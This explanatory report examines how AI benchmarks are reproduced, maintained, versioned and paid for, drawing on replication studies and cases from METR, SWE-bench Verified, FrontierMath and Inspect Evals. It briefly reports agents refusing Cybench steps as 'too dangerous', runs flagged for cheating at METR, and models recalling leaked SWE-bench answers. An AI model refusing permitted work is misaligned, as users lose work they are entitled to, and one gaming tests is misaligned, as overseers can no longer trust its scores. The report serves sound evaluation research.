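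The 81-point difference in success rate may not be due to the replies alone, because authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers or have methods that work more reliably. Raff adds that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. He reproduced 139 of his other 205 papers (68%) without any correspondence. If the papers whose authors replied were no harder than these, the replies raised his success rate by only 17 points, and part of that could be chance. The papers he wrote about were probably harder than average, so the true benefit may well be larger, but the study can't show how much.

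### Expert advice in two psychology experiments

To separate the value of an original author's help from the traits of authors who offer it, researchers have to assign help at random. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes a project in which psychologists did this. They wanted a finding that had strong published support but might depend on unwritten know-how. They chose a 1994 experiment on terror management theory, which holds that people have mental defences against the knowledge that they will die. In the original study, Americans who had reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

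Twenty-one American labs took part. A randomly chosen half learned only which study to repeat and had to design their own version without asking experts, essentially from the published method section. The others followed a set procedure that included changes and informal tips from several of the original authors.

Neither group found the effect. Lakens (2022) reports that in the published analysis of 1,550 participants in 17 labs, the two conditions differed by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.17. If no lab can produce the effect, advice can't strengthen it, so Klein and colleagues call the project "largely uninformative" about the value of the authors' involvement. The timing may also have mattered, because the labs collected their data around the 2016 American presidential election, and at least one original author had said they wouldn't run the study then.

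*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) followed up an earlier project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. In 11 cases, the replicators had gone ahead without resolving the original authors' concerns about the design. Only one of the 11 replications succeeded, and critics blamed the unresolved concerns. Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the 11, revised the protocols to address the concerns, and sent them for formal review by the original authors or, if they were unavailable or unwilling, by other experts. Some of the changes were large. For one study, they recruited students at elite universities instead of online workers. For another, they showed participants a video about affirmative action before asking them to judge situations that involved it.

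They then ran both the earlier and the revised protocol of each study, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites in total. The table gives the median effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Version of the ten studies | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| Earlier replications | 0.11 |
| Earlier protocols, run again | 0.04 |
| Revised protocols | 0.05 |

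Depending on the analysis, the revised protocols produced effects averaging 0.002 or 0.014 larger than the earlier protocols did. The upper bounds of the 95% intervals were 0.04 and 0.05. The original effects were on average 0.27 larger than those of the earlier replications, so even at these upper bounds, expert review would account for less than a fifth of that difference.

Two of the ten revised protocols gave statistically significant results and none of the earlier ones did, but direct comparisons of the two protocols for each study were less encouraging. The revised version did significantly better in one study, on willingness to reconcile after a conflict, and significantly worse in another, on racial attitudes. In a betting market on the outcomes, 31 researchers gave the two kinds of protocol almost the same chance of success (29% and 30%), and their bets didn't predict which studies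 would succeed.

Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise doesn't matter. The teams behind the earlier protocols had already sought the original materials and feedback from the original authors, so the experiment measured what formal review adds to a careful attempt. An independent evaluator with a paper and a code repository has had much less help and is closer to the unaided labs in Many Labs 4.

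### A parenting programme after its developers handed it over

Help from the original authors may matter more over many years than in a single replication. In 1999, Norway began adopting PMTO, an American programme in which therapists teach parents to manage children's behaviour problems. The developers' team trained the first generation of Norwegian therapists. A Norwegian team drawn from that generation trained the second, and Norwegians have trained every generation since.

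Askeland, Forgatch and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling up an Empirically Supported Intervention with Long-Term Outcomes*, followed seven generations of therapists. To qualify, each therapist submitted recordings of four sessions, which raters scored from 1 to 9 for knowledge of the programme, structure, teaching, rapport and the families' progress. The average score fell from 6.94 in the first generation to 6.34 in the second. An earlier analysis had predicted that the decline would continue, but the third generation averaged 6.95, and the next four stayed between 6.80 and 7.03.

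The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because therapists needed an average of at least 6 to qualify. There were 1,964 recordings for 491 qualified therapists, exactly four each, so the averages appear to leave out failed recordings and the 11 candidates who never passed. Another 64 failed at first and passed with new recordings. Even if the training had become much worse, the average among those who qualified could hardly have fallen far below 6. Askeland and colleagues acknowledge that they measured fidelity only at qualification, so they can't tell whether therapists kept following the programme as closely afterwards. One of them, Marion Forgatch, also helped develop the programme.

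The developers also stayed partly involved. Every year they tested the Norwegian raters against a common standard, and raters who failed had to take another test. Without this check, the raters could have become more lenient as the therapists became less faithful, and the scores would have stayed the same. For Ledger, the accounting group could similarly stop running the test but send evaluators a batch of explanations it had graded itself, so they could check whether the judging model still applied the same standard. This would take the group far less time than running the test.

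Besides the ratings, Askeland and colleagues cite a separate study of the first three generations, in which the programme's benefits for children did not shrink as it spread. But Norway is close to a best case, with stable government funding, a national centre, a leadership team that stayed the same for ten years, and 18 months of training for each therapist. *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, a review of such programmes, calls long-term fidelity of this kind "not typical" and notes that most outcome studies don't measure fidelity.

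### Three explanations for a weaker result

When a result weakens without the original authors, outsiders may have lacked know-how that never reached the paper. The authors may also have favoured their own work, for example by trying several analyses and reporting the best. Or the effect may never have existed, and the original result was luck. The explanations predict different results if the authors and outsiders all run the study again under rules fixed in advance:

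| Explanation | The authors | Outsiders with the authors' advice | Outsiders alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost know-how | Full effect | Full effect, if the advice covers the know-how | Weak or no effect |
| Authors' bias | Smaller effect | Smaller effect | Smaller effect |
| No real effect | None | None | None |

Raff's experience fits lost know-how best. He attributed his failures mainly to ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings, and rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. (He was recalling these reasons afterwards, because he hadn't recorded them at the time.)

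The most likely explanation for the Many Labs 4 result is that there was no effect to find, at least in that experiment. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* analysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. This doesn't refute the whole theory. In *Registered Replication Report*, 22 labs in 11 countries successfully repeated another experiment from the same field, which showed that researchers can prompt thoughts of death.

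The ten findings in Many Labs 5 probably don't share one explanation. When Ebersole and colleagues combined the original studies with all the replications, four of the ten effects were statistically significant, with a median of 0.10. Those four may be real effects that the original studies overestimated. Biased authors could have caused the overestimates, but so could journals that prefer striking results, even if every author was careful. The other six effects may not exist, or may need conditions that neither the authors nor the reviewers could identify.

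If the original authors' advice restores a result, that doesn't prove the outsiders lacked know-how, because authors can pass on their bias along with their knowledge. Suppose an outsider gets 50% on Ledger, the model developer suggests a different prompt, and the score rises to 65%. The new prompt may let the model use an ability it already had, or it may only suit Ledger's 40 items. Running both prompts on new items would help show which. ARC Prize, which had no stake in a higher score, did a similar check after OpenAI complained about the ARC-AGI-3 harness. It ran the games with both harnesses, and the results supported the complaint.

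### What carries over to AI evaluations

None of these studies randomly assigned whether an AI evaluation was run with its developer's help. Raff's study is the only one about AI, and he did not control which authors replied. The psychology experiments used random assignment, but their subjects were people.

An AI evaluator can copy far more of the original set-up than a psychologist can. No lab can recruit the original participants again or repeat the experiment in the politics of 1994, but anyone with Ledger's repository can run exactly the same items, prompt and scoring program. The code also contains many of the details that Raff had to ask authors for. His results are therefore a better guide to re-implementing a test from its description than to re-running its code. Evaluators often have to re-implement, however, and most AI results are published without even basic settings. Code also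 leaves out the reasons for choices such as Ledger's token limit.

The other big difference is that models can change within months. PMTO's core principles hardly changed in twenty years, so what the developers taught in 1999 was still useful in 2017. The accounting group's advice on how to prompt a 2024 model, however, may be useless or even harmful for a 2026 one, although its reasons for the token limit will still hold. Advice from a model's own developer also goes out of date, but it at least concerns the model under test.

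Both psychology experiments show that a study of the value of help has to start from a result that somebody can reproduce, and the same applies to AI. Many Labs 4 tested a finding with a long record of published support and still revealed almost nothing about expertise. AI researchers have an advantage because they can first run the original set-up several times to confirm that its score is stable.

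A randomised trial of AI evaluations could follow the design of Many Labs 4. Independent teams would run the same test on the same model with the same budget. A random half could question the test author, and the rest would get only the public files. The trial should measure how close each team's score is to the original set-up's score, because a team that overfits its prompt can score too high.

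Such a trial needs many teams. If teams' results typically vary by 5 points around their group's average, about 17 teams are needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit from the author's help. Extra runs by each team would reduce the random variation in its score but not the differences in skill and judgement between teams. Testing the model developer's help as well would mean recruiting more teams, unless AI agents could replace some of them.

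## How tests have been maintained, moved and retired

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on long-term upkeep comes from tests whose software, items or maintainers have changed. Four of these tests have public records detailed enough to show how the changes affected scores, or why the effect can't be determined.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

In 2023 METR built Vivaria, its own software for running agents. In January 2026 it moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the British AI Security Institute. At the same time, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person needs to complete them. Changing these estimates can change a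 model's time horizon even if the model's results stay the same, because the horizon is measured in human working time.

METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

METR tried to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks with both. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

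| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this conclusion. Its horizon fell by 7% with the new software and then rose by 19% with the new tasks. The published rise of 11% combines both effects, so it understates the effect of the new tasks.

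Switching from Vivaria to Inspect made o3's horizon 17% shorter on the old tasks but 3% longer on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third whether METR changed only the software or only the tasks. Both models had significantly higher average scores on the old tasks with Vivaria, and METR thinks Vivaria's harness drew out slightly stronger performance. METR reports no significant difference in average score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its horizon was a third longer with Inspect; a few long tasks can change a horizon a lot.

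The effects of the new software and the new tasks can therefore be separated well for three models and partly for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 had the largest rise in METR's published comparison, at 55%, but METR shows no software comparison for it, so the share that came from Inspect is unknown. The new tasks are the more likely cause, because the software made little difference for the other models on the new suite.

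Some of the 19 models that METR left out were no longer available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the harness, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. Those runs used Vivaria, so the new series mixes results from two kinds of software.

The trend since 2023 also changed, from a horizon that doubled every 165 days under the old estimates to one that doubled every 131 days under the new ones. That is a growth rate about 26% higher, though METR describes it as 20% faster progress, which is the reduction in doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them, but it considers the better suite worth the shift. METR still shows both versions on its website, so readers can check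 which one a figure comes from.

### SWE-bench Verified after its authors disagreed about it

SWE-bench Verified has several maintainers. The SWE-bench team wrote the original problems. Each pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with programs that check the fix. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500. The model being tested works on a copy of the project from the time of the bug report, and that copy needs software libraries from the same period. SWE-bench's *Versioning System* therefore assigns each problem a project version, which determines how to install the project.

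Old software is hard to keep running, so developers and outside evaluators have left out some of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used 477 for o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the same number for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repaired the rest and ran all 500 for later models. Epoch AI runs 484. The faults it typically finds are tests that need an internet connection and project versions that conflict with their listed libraries.

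A model that solves 75% of OpenAI's 477 problems could have scored anywhere from 72% to 76% on all 500. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 problems would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its version of the test, with a new harness, new environments and new token limits. It re-ran the most important models and removed older results from its default chart. Scores rose significantly, but Epoch AI changed all three components together, so readers can't tell from its changelog how much each contributed. METR's comparison has gaps but is more informative. Epoch AI has since released three smaller updates, and for each it published a dated note saying that it didn't expect existing scores to change.

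The SWE-bench team has the same problem with its own leaderboard for comparing models, and warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its harness may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling and leaves the temperature unset.

Eleven days after Epoch AI's rebuild, OpenAI withdrew its support for the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the checks required details a correct fix doesn't need. One set of checks failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", although the bug report didn't mention that name.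 In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features the report hadn't requested.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test if all the problems OpenAI didn't audit are sound. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

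Some models may have passed flawed problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden checks required a setting that the bug report didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the bug report for some problems. OpenAI doesn't give the number of problems, so the experiment shows that answers leaked but not how much this raised any model's score.

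OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. But in Cursor's experiment, models could look up existing fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still publishes scores for it, so one group's withdrawal doesn't retire a test that several groups maintain.

### FrontierMath's corrected second version

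Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath, so it could correct the test without depending on anyone else. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

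According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. Scores would be expected to rise if many of the stored answers had been wrong, because a model that solved such a problem correctly got no credit. If every error had been a wrong stored answer, a solver who got every problem right would have scored only 58% on the first version.

Epoch AI has kept the first version available. It also tells models the exact version of each mathematical library they can use, which protects the test from changes in those libraries. The time limit is harder to keep consistent. A model's program may run for 30 seconds on what the prompt describes as typical hardware for 2025, and the same program could do more in that time on a faster computer.

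An outsider could not have made these corrections, because the problems are secret and it takes a specialist to tell a wrong answer from one that is surprising but correct. Even with the test author in charge, the errors remained until 2026, well after the press had reported o3's disputed scores.

### The end of updates to simple-evals

OpenAI published *simple-evals*, a small library of tests, to be transparent about the scores it reported for its models. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would no longer update the library for new models or results. The repository still hosts reference code for the HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA tests.

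The announcement is clear about what has stopped, whereas many repositories are abandoned without such a clear notice. But other people still use the library, and its version of GPQA is one of the four that Epoch AI compared.

The results table that OpenAI left behind is hard to interpret without the people who made it. A footnote to the GPQA column mentions an adjustment to the rule for extracting the model's answer from its response, but doesn't explain the adjustment or indicate whether older scores predate it. According to another footnote, models from o1 onwards were tested on MATH-500, a newer version of the MATH test, so one column combines scores from two sets of problems. The table lists the prompt as "unknown" for the ten models from other companies.

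### How tests decay

Drift is a gradual change in what a test measures. In these cases it had several sources, only some of which left a trace in the test's files.

Broken dependencies are the best-documented reason that tests deteriorate. Each group that ran SWE-bench Verified lost a different number of problems because dependencies broke as the software aged, so a test gets worse over time if nobody maintains it.

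Outside websites cause similar losses. MLE-bench, which has models enter past machine-learning competitions, lost a whale-call recognition contest when the contest became unavailable. When tests let models search the web, new pages can give the answers away. Epoch AI says evaluators have to keep updating a list of banned sites for this reason.

No judging model disappeared in any of the four cases, so the evidence on that risk is indirect. SimpleQA relies on a judging model, and Epoch AI says the choice of model can affect scores considerably. METR's experience shows that developers withdraw old models. An evaluator who runs SimpleQA in a few years may have to use a different judging model, and OpenAI no longer updates the results that would show whether the change matters.

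Leaked answers raise scores without any change to the test. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR can check for leaks by recalculating results without them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10% without the public tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of public research-engineering tasks caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR notes that the model is generally good at this type of work, so the drop suggests a possible leak but doesn't confirm one.

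When maintainers fix a bug without announcing it, scores can change without the knowledge of the people who rely on them. OpenAI came close to this when it adjusted the GPQA scoring in simple-evals and disclosed only that it had done so. Even careful maintainers make many changes that can affect scores. In the three weeks after rebuilding SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI upgraded the underlying framework, corrected how it counted one company's tokens and rewrote the logic that gives tools to OpenAI's models.

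Finally, models can outgrow a test. In May 2026, METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Good tests can last a while, though. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that GPQA, written in late 2023, remained useful for about two years.

### What a handover package should contain

A maintenance procedure can deal with most of these problems if it starts before the test author leaves. None of the four cases followed a complete procedure, but together they provide most of the parts of one.

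Moving a test to a new team begins with a handover package, the files and notes that the team needs. The closest thing to a standard list is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of both the tested model and the judging model, along with the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all the settings. It also recommends labelling runs as trial or final, which prevents a successor from mistaking a debugging run for the original result.

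The Network wrote this list for evaluators keeping their own records, and a successor needs more. For Ledger, the accounting group should add:

- a complete copy of the virtual computer, including the spreadsheet library, so that nobody has to install old software again
- the 40 corrected spreadsheets, and the explanations that the human bookkeepers graded
- the reason for each limit, including the 20,000 tokens
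- a list of known faults and of items that the group left out, with the reasons
- the name of someone who can decide whether an odd item is a mistake or intentional

The last entry is easy to overlook. An outsider who found that SWE-bench Verified required a function called "get_annotation" could not have known from the files whether the developers intended that requirement.

### The conformance run and the reference model

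The new team then does a conformance run to check that the test still behaves as it did for the old team. This works best in three stages, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

In the first stage, which needs no AI model, the team runs the known correct answers through the scorer. For Ledger, all 40 corrected spreadsheets should pass and all 40 uncorrected ones should fail. SWE-bench has this check built in, since some of its test programs must fail on the original code and pass after the correct fix.

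In the second stage, the team re-scores the stored outputs from the original run. Ledger's scoring program involves no randomness, so its grades should match the old ones exactly, and even one difference means that something has changed. The judging model may grade a few explanations differently each time, so the team has to compare how often the model agrees with the human bookkeepers before and after the move.

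Only the third stage requires new runs. The team re-runs a reference model, which is an unchanged model with stored results, and checks whether the new and stored scores are within the equivalence margin it chose beforehand. It should also compare the results item by item.

METR's comparison of Vivaria with Inspect is the closest published example of this third stage. METR ran five models and examined individual tasks as well as averages. But it does not specify a margin, and it checks the new horizons against confidence intervals that it admits are too wide for the purpose.

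At least one reference model should have public weights that the team can store and run itself, because a commercial model may be withdrawn or altered. It should also solve some items and fail others, since a model that fails everything can't do worse when the test breaks. Using more than one reference model is better. If METR had used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations of tasks and software, it would have concluded that neither made any difference.

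The three stages detect different kinds of drift:

| Source of drift | Known answers | Re-scoring | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken dependency | Usually | Only in the scorer | Yes |
| Changed website | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the model uses it |
| New judging model | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent change to the scorer | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Change at the provider | No | No | Yes, if the provider serves the model |
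| Leaked answers | No | No | No |

A team can't use a reference model to detect leaked answers, because the newer models are the ones that have seen them. It has to compare scores on public and secret items, as METR did, or write new items. The other kinds of drift can appear at any time, so it makes sense to repeat the conformance run on a schedule as well as after a move.

### Version numbers that track comparability

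Every change to a working test needs a record. Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect framework, adopted an unusually explicit system for this in February 2026. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, each test has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt, a different dataset or different scoring, could make a model's results no longer comparable with its earlier ones. The letter changes when the commands needed to run the test change. Neither ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

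MLE-bench changes the number in its version label when an update could affect scores, and the letter when an update adds options. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skips the whale competition, which is missing. Version 4-B followed a week later. The number changed because the time limit per item rose to six minutes, and the letter changed because users could now set memory and processor capacity.

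Inspect Evals increases a test's main version number whenever a bug fix affects results. This is stricter than the International Network's suggested three-part version numbers, where the last and least prominent part indicates bug fixes, so a fix that moved every score by 5 points could look trivial. With Inspect Evals, a reader who sees version 3 on one score and version 4 on another can check the test's changelog for the reason.

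An Inspect Evals version number covers only the test's own files. Two evaluators can both run MLE-bench 4-B with different providers, judging models, harnesses or amounts of memory, so Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* goes too far in saying that results with the same version number are comparable.

The version number can also rise for a test that hasn't changed, because all tests in an evaluation share one version. Nor does the number show how much a change affects results. In the same guide, GPT-4o finished above the median in 45.5% of competitions with version 3-A and 59.1% with version 4-B. The guide attributes the improvement to the longer time limit, but it also reports standard errors of more than 10 points and advises readers to treat differences of that size as noise.

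Deviations in a particular run need their own log because they don't change the test for anyone else. Epoch AI's note on SWE-bench Verified is a good example, since it gives the number of problems left out, the reason, the estimated effect and the worst case, 3.2 points. If the log entry were only "16 problems excluded", the next evaluator would have to repeat that work.

### Backfilling or freezing

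Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* offers two options for when the comparability number changes between two results. In its example, GPT-4o scores 90.9% on MLE-bench version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4. The guide says these scores are only illustrative, and the difference could be due to version 4's longer time limit.

The first option is backfilling, which means running older models on the new version. The evaluator reruns GPT-4o on version 4 and compares the result with GPT-5's. This keeps the improvements to the test, but the evaluator must rerun every older model in the comparison, which is impossible for models that no longer exist.

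The second is freezing, where the evaluator installs version 3 and runs GPT-5 on it. If an old version is no longer offered, the evaluator finds the change that introduced 4-B in the code's history and installs the code from just before it. Old results remain usable, so only the new model has to be run. But the evaluator also keeps every known fault, and things outside the code can still change. For example, a version of MLE-bench from before 3-A would still try to use the competition that is no longer available.

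Freezing works for measuring change over a short period, when the old version still runs and its faults are minor. Backfilling is better for a series that has to last, because the faults of a frozen test usually matter more as models improve. Both options get expensive when a test changes often (MLE-bench needed a new comparability number after seven days). This expense is a drawback to a suggestion by Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski that test authors continually improve their tests, as open-source programmers do with their software.

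METR combined the two in January 2026, backfilling 14 models and keeping the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to extend the trend back to 2019. A conversion factor calculated from the models with both estimates wouldn't work for the rest, because the changes METR reported ranged from a fall of 57% to a rise of 55%.

### A bug fix that breaks the series

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in how it calculated time horizons. METR assumes that a model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t follows this curve:

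p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR's software was supposed to choose the h and β that best fit the results, but it also penalized large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat.

For a strong model, a flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at 4 hours if β is 1, but at 5.7 hours if β is 0.8. Most of METR's tasks are too short to show where a strong model's success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends heavily on the curve's steepness. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short.

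The first part of the procedure works well in this case. METR had stored the result of every attempt, so it could recalculate the horizons of old models without running them again, including models their developers had withdrawn. It published the old and corrected estimates side by side and recorded the date of the fix.

METR fell short by not changing the version number. The series is still called Time Horizon 1.1, so figures from before and after the fix have the same label. Someone who compares Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes from January with Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes from late March will conclude that the horizon grew 2.2-fold. If the fix cut the January figure by the full 20%, the true growth was 2.8-fold. Inspect Evals' rule would have required a new version number, which would have warned the reader.

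It is also not obvious that the fix improved the test. METR checked how well each type of curve predicted results on tasks it hadn't used for fitting, and the faulty and corrected versions did about equally well. A curve with the same steepness for every model did best. The fix was still justified because the published method should match the one METR uses, and because the mistake exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models, which the series is meant to track. An error that shifted all models by the same amount would matter less. FrontierMath's errors were closer to that kind, since the ranking hardly changed, so old comparisons between models probably still hold even though the old scores were too low.

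FrontierMath is the harder case for the procedure because recalculating old scores may not be enough. If Epoch AI corrected only the stored answer to a problem, it can re-score a model's old response. If it changed the question, it would need a new response, which it can't get from a model that has been withdrawn.

For such models, an evaluator can still compare results on the items that didn't change. FrontierMath has 203 such items. METR's January revision left 102 tasks untouched and changed only the human time estimate for another 13, so old attempts at 115 tasks remain valid. This comparison needs no new runs if the handover package includes item-level results. But the unchanged items aren't a random sample. Models often fail faulty items, so the remaining items will tend to look easier, and a score on them isn't equivalent to a score on either full version of the test.

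The old score should stay in the record with its old version number. If an evaluator has to include it in a newer series, the chart can show that it comes from a different test, as METR did by plotting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in two colours.

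## What money, staff and time allow

Conformance runs and backfilling require money for the model calls and time to examine the results. An evaluator short of either can still run a test by repeating it fewer times, lowering the token limit or leaving the transcripts (the full records of what the model did) unread. But each of these savings changes which conclusions the score can support.

### What a run costs

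Princeton University hosts the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents with itemised costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that running nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 at September 2025 token prices. The money covered 21,730 task attempts, at about $1.84 each.

Costs varied widely with the benchmark, model and harness. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, where agents operate live websites, cost over $450. Input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as those for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Online Mind2Web, running GPT-5 with one harness cost $171 and running Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their scores were two points apart.

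Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as the rest of the leaderboard, so they tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Such omissions affect the most expensive models, which are often the ones people most want to know about. Prices have also changed since 2025. ARC Prize's tests of twelve GPT-6 Astra configurations cost about $360,000, nine times as much as all of HAL.

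Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined Epoch AI's records of token use with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the price of running the model with the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18. Both can happen because the best models use far more tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the bill grows tenfold. The range of 3 to 18 is rough, since the frontier samples contain only five to seven models per benchmark.

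Suppose a yearly budget covers sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond on the best current model. A year later, the same budget would cover five runs if the price tripled and less than one if it rose 18-fold. On the same assumptions as before, cutting the runs for each set-up from sixteen to five would lower the chance that two identical set-ups pass a 3-point equivalence test from 99% to about 53%.

Evaluators who don't need the newest models face less financial pressure. Across all the models in the data, the average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some individual runs cost thousands of dollars.

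### Engineers, reviewers and human baselines

Getting a test to work also takes staff time. Before HAL's shared software existed, setting up one benchmark could take an engineer a week, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Some of the work came from changes that no test author could have predicted, such as OpenAI's removal of a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses. For open models, Epoch AI describes a "laborious and costly" search for a reliable provider, in which evaluators repeatedly try to reproduce known scores.

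The roughly 1,000 runs behind a METR time-horizon estimate should finish in about a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating. An evaluator with only a week's access to an unreleased model would probably have to skip part of this work. If METR had skipped the human review for GPT-5.4, its time-horizon estimate for the model would have stayed at about 13 hours instead of falling to 6.

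METR also says limited capacity delays some measurements and rules out others. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It prioritizes measurements that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

Human baselines are another expense. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt a task, and averages the times of those who succeed to estimate how long it takes a person. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. These are cheaper, but errors in them cause errors in the time horizon.

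Baselines also get more expensive as models improve, because the tasks have to be longer. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for horizons above 16 hours. Adding twenty 16-hour tasks, with three successful human attempts at each, would take 960 hours of skilled work, plus time spent on failed attempts.

### What each saving does to the score

Fewer repeats make a score less precise but don't bias it up or down. When Epoch AI compared providers, it ran each model four times instead of the usual 8 to 32, citing cost. Four runs were enough to expose faulty providers but not to show that two providers were equivalent, because even identical set-ups would pass a 3-point equivalence test only 36% of the time.

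Evaluators who don't read transcripts can miss an error that affects every run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 agents' attempts at tau-bench Airline, a simulation of an airline's customer service. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They also used AI models to judge whether the grading was fair, then checked the results by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as a stored answer that contradicted the airline's policy.

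The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent would solve five times out of five. Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents reliably solved fewer than 2% of the flawed tasks. More repeats would only have produced a more precise figure of about 21%. But the search was designed to find unfairly hard tasks, so it was less likely to find tasks that agents passed without deserving to.

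Searching transcripts for keywords takes less time than reading them, but it misses a lot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation on Cybench with unexpectedly low scores. Reading some of the transcripts showed that agents were declining steps they called "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found only a few cases, because the models refused in many different ways.

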